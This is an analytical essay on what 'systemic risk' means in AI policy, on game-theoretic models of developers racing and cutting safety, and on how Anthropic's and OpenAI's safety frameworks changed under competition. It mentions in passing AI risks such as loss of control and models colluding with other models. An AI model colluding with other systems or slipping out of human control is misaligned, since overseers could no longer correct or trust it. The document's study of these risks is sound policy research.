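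The European definition overlaps with the complexity sense in the Act's third element, spread across the value chain. This element covers cases of shared exposure, such as a thousand products built on the same flawed model. A nerve gas attack doesn't require such spread, because a terrorist needs access to only one copy of a model. By this standard, large-scale discrimination is more systemic than a nerve gas attack, since it can spread from one biased model to many products. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* shows that an earlier draft of the Code included large-scale discrimination. The final list of four risks does not, although signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights in general.

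The Act does mention chain reactions in Recital 110, which is explanatory and doesn't have the force of a definition. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the recital in full. The recital's last example, after weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation, is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

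### The same word in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those resulting from "widespread deployment" of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and note in a footnote that the EU uses the term differently. The Report covers all four of the Code's specified risks but classes none of them as systemic. It puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

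The Report calls only two risks systemic, the effects of AI on the labour market and on human autonomy. Evidence available before December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Early studies suggested that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a system's output without checking it. AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of growing loneliness.

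Either effect can be large without spreading. If a million people each become slightly worse at checking what they read, the combined effect may matter a great deal even though nobody has affected anyone else. Three cases show how much the meanings differ.

| Case | EU law | International AI Safety Report | Complexity research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the most advanced models helps a terrorist to make nerve gas | Systemic | Malicious use | Not systemic |
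| Thousands of employers replace junior staff with AI | Systemic only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse | Systemic | Systemic if lost wages reduce spending and so cost more jobs |
| Small, specialised trading programs set off one another's sales | Outside the definition | Outside its scope, which is general-purpose AI | Systemic |

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has worked with all three meanings. She co-wrote Hacker and colleagues' paper, which starts from the financial idea of cascading failure, and Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, which adopts the Act's definition, and she belonged to the Report's writing group. The meanings reflect the documents' different purposes rather than rival camps, and a claim that is true under one may be false under another. For example, "systemic risks are usually gradual" fairly describes the Report's two examples but not a nerve-gas attack.

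### A database of 1,725 risks

A researcher can avoid choosing between definitions by collecting everything. The 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks, or about 23 from each. Every entry comes with its source, a quotation and a page number, so that anyone can check what the original said. The compilers classify the entries in two ways, which they explain on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

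Their causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk.

| Question | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action leads to it? | AI, human, other |
| Intent: was it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing: when does it arise? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

That makes 27 combinations, but none of them shows whether a risk comes from competition or interaction. If developers A and B both cut their testing, the entity is human and the timing is before deployment, just as for a lazy developer with no rival. The retailer's three programs would count as AI, unintentional and after deployment, and so would a single chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

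Some of the codes also depend heavily on judgement. In the case of the stolen model, the managers wanted to launch on time, not to have the model stolen. Two careful coders could disagree about whether the theft was an "expected outcome" if the managers knew it was possible, so any figure for the share of AI risks that are intentional would depend partly on the coders' judgement. "Other" is also ambiguous, because it covers both causes that are neither human nor AI and passages that don't make the cause clear.

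The domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. They divide into 24 subdomains, none of which has "systemic" in its name. "Competitive dynamics" (6.4) is under socioeconomic and environmental harms, along with inequality and the energy use of data centres. "Multi-agent risks" (7.6) is under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, along with the welfare of AI systems.

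The compilers describe this as a classification by effect, but subdomains 6.4 and 7.6 are mostly about causes. On the website, 6.4 covers developers or states that race for advantage and so increase the chance of releasing unsafe, error-prone systems. Error-prone systems also have their own subdomain, 7.3, so a passage about a rushed model that fails could reasonably go in either. Subdomain 7.6 includes conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures, which have little in common except that they involve several systems. A reader looking for literature on cascades can start there, but will have to read the entries and separate them by hand.

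### Thirteen risks and fifty sources

Uuk and colleagues searched more narrowly, using three databases (Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein) to find how academic writers describe systemic risk from AI. They compared two sets of search terms on a sample of results and chose the set that required phrases such as "systemic risk" or "existential harm". Of the results it found, 24.8 per cent were relevant, compared with 13.4 per cent for the set that allowed words such as "systemic" and "risk" to appear separately.

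It returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened all the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86. The team then made what they call a rapid review of the 86 and drew up two lists. One contains 13 categories of systemic risk:

- control, security and warfare
- democracy, governance, power and information
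- discrimination and fundamental rights
- the economy and the environment
- harms to non-humans
- irreversible change

The second list contains 50 sources of risk, meaning causes or contributing factors. It includes most of the mechanisms behind collective-action and systemic risks. Among them are "dangerous development races", in which competitive pressure leads to neglect of safety, "winner-take-all dynamics" and "geopolitical competition for superiority". The list also includes "algorithmic monoculture", where many users depend on the same few models, and "risks from network interconnectivity", where trouble in one part of a network spreads through the rest. "Combination failures" are harms that come from regulatory, managerial and operational failings together. Both lists are alphabetical, with no links between them, so a reader can't tell which of the 13 risks are attributed to races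 in the literature.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that in this first version, dated November 2024, a significant portion of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, the search terms came from a brief and unstructured reading, and a fuller coding was still under way. The choice of search terms probably mattered most. They searched for "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction", "societal" and "large-scale" risks or harms as well as systemic ones, which favoured large harms over harms that spread. The search would have missed a study of cascading failures that used none of those phrases. It did find *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, but that paper was among the 26 they rejected at the last check. They recorded that it "did not discuss risks", which is an odd reason given that its title mentions failure modes.

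They also say that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden event. The Code's drafters used the same legal definition and listed four risks, and at least two of them, weapons and cyberattacks, are most frightening as sudden events. The definition is evidently loose enough to support either list.

### What a count of mentions can show

Counting the spreadsheet's 1,725 entries by category measures how much attention each kind of risk has received, not how serious it is. The counts can show, for example, that framework writers have said a lot about misinformation and little about several AI systems acting on one another, which is useful to anyone looking for neglected subjects.

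The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a count of how many frameworks mention a risk doesn't measure either. Suppose that 60 frameworks mention biased hiring software and six mention a cascade between trading programs. The bias could still be ten times as likely as the cascade or a tenth as likely, and it might be so common that some writers left it out as too obvious. Uuk and colleagues say they are not judging whether any of the risks they list is plausible.

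A count should be read with care, even as a measure of attention. A framework that splits cyberattacks into eight types may contribute eight entries where another contributes one. Writers also borrow from each other, so ten mentions may go back to a single argument. Uuk and colleagues took some of their search terms from the AI Act, organised their findings with its definition and examples, and offered the taxonomy to help people writing guidance for the Act. This is legitimate, but it means that agreement between the law and the taxonomy is weak evidence that either is right. The lists also share contributors. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both the taxonomy and the repository, and Carina Prunkl co-wrote the taxonomy and was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report.

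### How a race disappears

Taxonomies that sort risks by cause can give competition its own heading, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, but a list sorted by effect can easily omit it. Suppose a government expects twelve serious AI incidents over some period: four cyberattacks, four accidents with dangerous pathogens and four cases of mass manipulation. Suppose also that in three of the four incidents of each kind, a developer had cut its testing to keep up with a rival. A list by effect would show three problems of equal size, and an official might set up a programme for each. The list would leave out competition, even though it contributed to nine of the twelve incidents, more than twice as many as any heading on the list contains.

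The official documents come close to this. The Code's long appendix on sources of systemic risk includes models that collude with other models, models that fail to coordinate with them, and weak security at the developer, but not competition between developers. Bengio and colleagues mention that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, though they list this among the difficulties of managing risks rather than among the risks. That is a defensible place for a cause, but anyone who reads only the chapter on risks will miss it.

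The omission could also affect what investigators learn. After a serious incident, a signatory of the Code has to report the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. In the case of the stolen model, the report should reveal that managers skipped the security review. But the Code doesn't require the company to explain why they skipped it, and the company has little reason to volunteer that a rival was about to launch.

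The Code understandably leaves out competition, because it is addressed to one developer at a time and no developer can control its rivals. One provision is still directly relevant to the race. It suggests that at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for testing a model, for most risks and methods of evaluation. If A and B both followed this, neither could gain a lead by skipping those four weeks. But the figure is only an example, and a developer that has not signed the Code has not promised to follow it.

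## Why would competing developers choose less safety than they want?

A developer that spends four weeks on testing loses little if its rivals also wait, but may lose the lead if they don't. The payoff tables for developers A and B allowed only two choices, care or haste, whereas real developers decide *how much* care to take, often against several rivals whose abilities they can only guess. Economists have modelled races since the late 1970s, at first between firms trying to patent the same invention. The loser of a patent race loses its investment, and models of AI races add a disaster that can ruin the losers as well as the winner.

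### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

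A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *m* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *m* is 10, a team that drops all precautions gains one point in a contest where scores often differ by several. If *m* is 0.1, that one point outweighs any difference in skill.

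Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation in AI research, since organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then face the same decision, so we can look for a safety level *s* from which no team gains by changing alone.

Let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/*m*, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to the team, while a rival's win at the same level of safety is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/*m*. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Its AI is then more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives

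*s* = *m*/(*ne*), or *s* = 1 if *m*/(*ne*) is more than 1.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. Safety falls as rivals are added because a team that expects to win only one time in five has less to lose from building an unsafe AI than one that expects to win half the time, while the gain from cutting safety doesn't depend on *n*.

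None of the teams wants this outcome. If two teams both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and never cause a disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.5. At the equilibrium each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so the expected payoff is only 0.25. Complete safety is unstable because a team's best reply to a completely safe rival is a safety level of 0.82, which raises its own payoff to 0.54. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70. Further replies fall to 0.62, then 0.57, and eventually settle at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

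The 50 per cent figure depends heavily on enmity, however. If *e* is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams choose complete safety under the formula and no disasters occur. An enmity of 1 is extreme for companies because it means coming second is as bad as the catastrophe, and the runner-up in a market usually stays in business.

### What the teams know about one another

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know no capabilities with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

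| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When all capabilities are known, the danger depends on how close the race is. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, so it won't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. A larger lead allows more caution, while two level teams will both abandon nearly all precautions.

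A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. Disaster then happens only if a weak team wins. Adding teams can therefore make the race safer, because at least one of them is likely to be strong. With *m* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. In the other two cases, adding teams never lowers the risk.

This result does not mean that AI companies should keep everything secret. It concerns what teams know about each other's ability, whereas an agreement to be careful depends on what they know about each other's conduct. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In the last row of the table, where enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

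### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance that the technology ends in "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly, even without any new investment in the industry.

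A firm can sometimes slow its competitors by convincingly committing itself to caution. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result for two teams when *m* and *e* are both 1. If one team could bind itself to complete safety, the other's best reply would be a safety level of 0.82, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 12 per cent. The cautious team would win only one race in three, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 because its wins would always be safe. Its rival's expected payoff would be 0.54.

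The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the first team would do better still by breaking its word and dropping to 0.70. A press release that the team can withdraw next month therefore gives the rival no reason to slow down.

The paper also identifies a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm in markets below that size, but in larger markets firms race even though the expected value is negative. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

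Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well and nothing to its rival. Whoever builds it, there is a 70 per cent chance of doom, which is a loss of 60 for each firm. Building AGI is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60, or −12, so a firm would rather nobody built it. But if its rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −42. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −27, the average of −12 and −42, so the firm joins.

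If doom were ten times as bad, staying out would be worth −420 and joining −405, so joining would still be better by 15 points. The harm from doom cancels out because the firm bears it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) develops this argument in a formal model. In the usual theory of investment, the risk of a costly mistake is a reason to wait. But when the winner gains a large advantage, the fear of coming second removes most of the value of waiting, and players race however large the catastrophe would be.

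The cancellation works only if the rival will go ahead. In the invented example, if a firm knew its rival would stay out, it would do the same, since 0 is better than −12. This is the stag hunt again, and assurance that the rival will stay out would be enough to solve it. A charge that fell only on the firm that built the system would also help, because it would not cancel. If the charge were above 30 points, staying out would be better even if the rival were determined to build.

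Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that executives who invest billions in AI may call for regulation partly out of self-interest, since it would bind their rivals too. But whether a rule helps can depend on the number of firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it can also lower the risk of doom, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that size, it raises the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market of two or three developers but reduce it in a market of many.

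### States and the security dilemma

A company that falls behind in the race loses profits, but a state that falls behind may fear for its survival. Political scientists call it a *security dilemma* when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and the second state's response leaves both less secure than when they started. This can happen even if neither state intends to attack. Suppose one state speeds up its AI programme to find the flaws in its own computer networks before an attacker does. The resulting system can also find flaws in a rival's networks. The rival can observe what the system can do but not what its owners intend, so it speeds up its own programme.

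The dilemma is usually worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can distinguish offensive tools from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, since one general-purpose model can write both malicious code and the patch that stops it. This is one reason to doubt that treaties modelled on nuclear arms control would work. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

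Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much risk a frightened government might accept. Suppose a state can either win with safety *s* or let a completely careful rival win, which it values at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. It prefers to win whenever *s* is more than 1 − *e*, so it will accept any risk of disaster up to *e*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the model, an enmity of only 0.1 is enough for a state to accept a 10% risk.

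Some people think agreement is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government that took AGI seriously enough to worry about safety would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake. He called an arms-control equilibrium in a tight race "extremely unstable" because one side could too easily break out of it (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

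This argument assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, but the security dilemma implies that it is partly a response to one's own. One of the main objections in *Against racing to AGI* is that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. Reassurance can therefore work if the two states are in a stag hunt, but not if each wants to dominate the other.

Whether the state that is behind deploys a risky technology also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable that state is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy such a technology now or wait until they learn to make it safer. If the two states are only moderately adversarial, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The worrying case is when the laggard is capable and the two states are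 bitter enemies. A race therefore doesn't always push the state in second place to gamble, although *Racing to the Precipice* might suggest that it does.

### Does safety always cost speed?

Every model so far assumes that a developer gives up speed for safety. This is clearly true in some cases, such as the releases delayed for extra testing that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions. But the models can't show how common such cases are, because they assume the trade-off. *Against racing to AGI* cites Armstrong and colleagues among those who have argued that racing sacrifices safety, but their model is poor evidence for that claim because it subtracts safety from capability by definition.

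Some safety work also makes a better product. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to control and easier to sell. In the race model, this work adds to a team's score, so a competing team would do it even if it cared nothing about safety. The race argument therefore applies only to other safety work, such as tests for rare disasters, protection for people who are not customers, and checks whose benefit buyers cannot see. The argument is still important because these measures matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

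The pace of safety research can also affect whether firms race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Faster safety research favours restraint, because firms then give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. But even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough.

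### Second place and shared prizes

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. Where moving first brings an advantage, competition leads to premature deployment, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm that enters a market late can learn from the first firm's mistakes, which can reverse this result. Firms may hold back so that their rivals run the experiments for them, and then too few of them enter the market.

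The value of being ahead can also vary by degrees. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep scaling up a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every step raises the hazard, the rate at which a disaster that would end both firms' profits could strike. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when it reaches 0.3. If a firm's share depends on its lead, they may go on until it reaches 0.8. These figures come from arbitrary parameters, but they show that sharing the prize can make firms stop much earlier.

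Even firms that split the market evenly continue past the starting hazard, because a better technology is worth more to each of them. A monopolist would do the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore divides the pressure to race into three parts: discounting (firms prefer profits now to profits later), the hazard externality (part of the danger falls on others), and the contest with rivals. An agreement to share the prize would weaken the contest, but an impatient firm would still have its other reasons to hurry.

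### Who suffers the disaster?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff in a disaster to zero, which assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and co-authors, assumes instead that a developer who skips precautions bears the risk of disaster alone. Developers in this model need a certain number of rounds to reach the goal, and taking precautions lowers a developer's payoff in each round and makes it advance more slowly than those who skip them.

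Developers' incentives are very different if a disaster would harm only the developer who caused it. Suppose two careful developers would split a prize evenly, while a careless developer would beat a careful one to the whole prize but lose everything with probability *p*. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, carelessness is the better choice against a careful rival only if 1 − *p* is more than a half. A developer facing a 60 per cent risk would therefore be careful without any regulation. If a disaster would instead harm everyone, no risk is high enough to stop a firm whose rival is going to build anyway.

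Real harms lie between these extremes. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice mainly damages the company that made it, while an engineered pandemic would also hurt all of that company's competitors. Fear of losing customers may therefore make developers careful about ordinary failures but do little to make them careful about catastrophes. Regulators who see developers handling ordinary failures well should not infer that they are handling catastrophic risks well too.

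The risk of a shared disaster can still deter a firm from racing if its own restraint reduces the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading firm's technology sets the level of risk, so the leader can lower the risk by pausing. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as it advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival advances, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the top speed of development. If only one firm slows to the pace of safety research, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α. If both slow, each firm's profit growth falls by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's progress also slows.

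In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is ½, which makes the two costs 1 and 0.5. If the hazard is constant and below 0.5, the firms prefer racing even to a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather slow down together, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 1, a leading firm gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

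*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about high risk, but both conclusions can hold because the effect of high risk depends on what one firm's pause would achieve. If a rival is about to build something equally dangerous, a pause achieves nothing, however large the disaster would be. If the leader is far enough ahead that its pause would keep everyone safe for some time, a larger potential disaster gives it a stronger reason to pause. A developer with a clear lead is therefore better placed to show restraint than one that is level with its rivals.

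### Can a company see its rival stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* opens with this exchange, then shows that two firms could stop without such an agreement if each saw immediately when the other had stopped.

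The argument works backwards from the point at which the hazard is so high that a firm would not want to advance even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. Neither firm therefore has a reason to go past that point, and the race ends there, although they may already have taken a good deal of risk.

Now suppose each firm finds out only after a delay that the other has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, while its rival keeps raising the danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Shorter delays rule out this equilibrium, but each firm still wants to stop second, once it has proof that the other has stopped.

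Delays in seeing new capabilities are a practical problem because developers can use models internally that outsiders have not seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which a new capability becomes visible only on deployment. At low risk, joint restraint fails however short the lag is, and at high risk it can survive any lag. At intermediate risk, it can survive only up to a maximum lag. With the example's values and a discount rate of 3, this maximum is about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Early access to internal models is therefore most valuable at intermediate risk.

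Verification would change developers' incentives most directly. *Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that each party could do better by cooperating, whatever the others did, if there were credible checks, penalties that rise with the offence, and controls on who may enter the field. It draws lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and from the shared infrastructure of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Unlike nuclear arms control, cooperation on AI could also bring faster progress, a benefit members would lose by leaving.

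Even when developers can inspect each other, they may still doubt that a rival will respond sensibly to what it learns. In a further version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If both consider this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and a race to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop. An agreed date on which both must stop would remove the temptation to wait, since neither could gain by insisting on stopping second.

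## Does the record of AI companies show competition lowering safety?

The race models predict what developers would do from assumed payoffs, so they cannot show what any real company has done. Convincing evidence would be a case in which a company weakened a safeguard, for example by shortening a test, and documents or testimony show that a rival's conduct was a reason. Other explanations, such as a new finding that the safeguard was useless, should also be unlikely. By this standard, the public record up to November 2026 contains good evidence that competition has weakened companies' promises about safety, but much weaker evidence that it has weakened their precautions.

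Pauses in training are hard to interpret as evidence about whether competition lowers safety, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without rivals. If a developer stops training for eleven days, competition has evidently not removed all its caution, but it might have stopped for thirty days if it had no rivals.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

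Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME a similar explanation. A blog post, gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), quotes him as doubting that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" and mentioning competitors.

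An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic still promises. The last row below follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
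| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless or reveals too little to judge | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promise to delay is firmest when Anthropic is far ahead, which is when the race models predict the least pressure to cut corners. It no longer applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the models predict the most pressure. Anthropic would still have to explain itself in that case. If it judged the risk from the whole industry to be high and went ahead partly because its own models added little to that risk, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors. Its board and its Long-Term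 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve.

This is the clearest documented case of competition changing a safety policy, but it has two limits. First, Anthropic acted on an expectation about its rivals, since it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In the race models, such an expectation is enough to lower safety. Second, and more important, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It gave up a promise about more capable models that it had not yet built, but it undertook to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters that block dangerous requests.

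Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new version. It wrote that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and precautions that one company might be unable to take alone. It quoted a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

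Competition seems to bear on that last reason too, even though a monopolist could not keep those hackers out either. Under the old policy, an unattainable safeguard meant a pause, and a monopolist could have waited until the safeguard became possible. Any company that waits loses revenue, but a company with rivals also loses its position, and Anthropic's explanation depends on that second loss.

One commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and objected that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on other companies, it could have written that. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that freedom does not replace the pledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's caution slows its rival only if the team cannot go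 back on it, and Anthropic's board could revise this pledge at any time. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten months earlier, requires safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" capability. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in the same area. Models with High capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and those with Critical capability could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the other developer's release and lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the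 change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, said more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, but there is a reasonable defence of it. If anyone can download a model that helps to make a pathogen, a refusal by OpenAI's model protects few people. Even a company with no interest in winning a race might notice this.

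This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless release creates 100 units of risk, and that each of five other developers would add 5 by relaxing its own safeguards. Each can sincerely say that 5 is not a meaningful increase on 100, but if all five relax, they add 25. Requiring each company to stay more protective than the careless developer helps only a little, because a company whose safeguards rate 10 on some scale could drop to 3 if its rival's rate 2. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness when it relies on how little risk the company's own models add, although Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

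OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate would make the decision and can overrule the company's safety advisers, though the board of directors may reverse it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework as a whole does not bind the company to any particular precaution. The clause is therefore evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards. It would be evidence that competition had lowered them only if OpenAI used it, which the company would have to announce.

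### Tests and safeguards that may have weakened

A handful of smaller cases come closer to actual practice. In each, the published explanation has nothing to do with a rival.

| Case | What may have weakened | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full evaluations fall due after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | The shorter cycle left too little time for thorough tests |
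| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4 | Frequent releases call for automated tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the dangers the standard addresses |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Critics claim it left out required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The requirement did not apply |

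The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions the reports of shorter reviews. A review can be shorter because automation has sped it up or because the launch date is close, and its length alone is not enough to tell which. OpenAI attributed its frequent releases to new training methods. Competition might also have been a reason, but OpenAI did not cite it.

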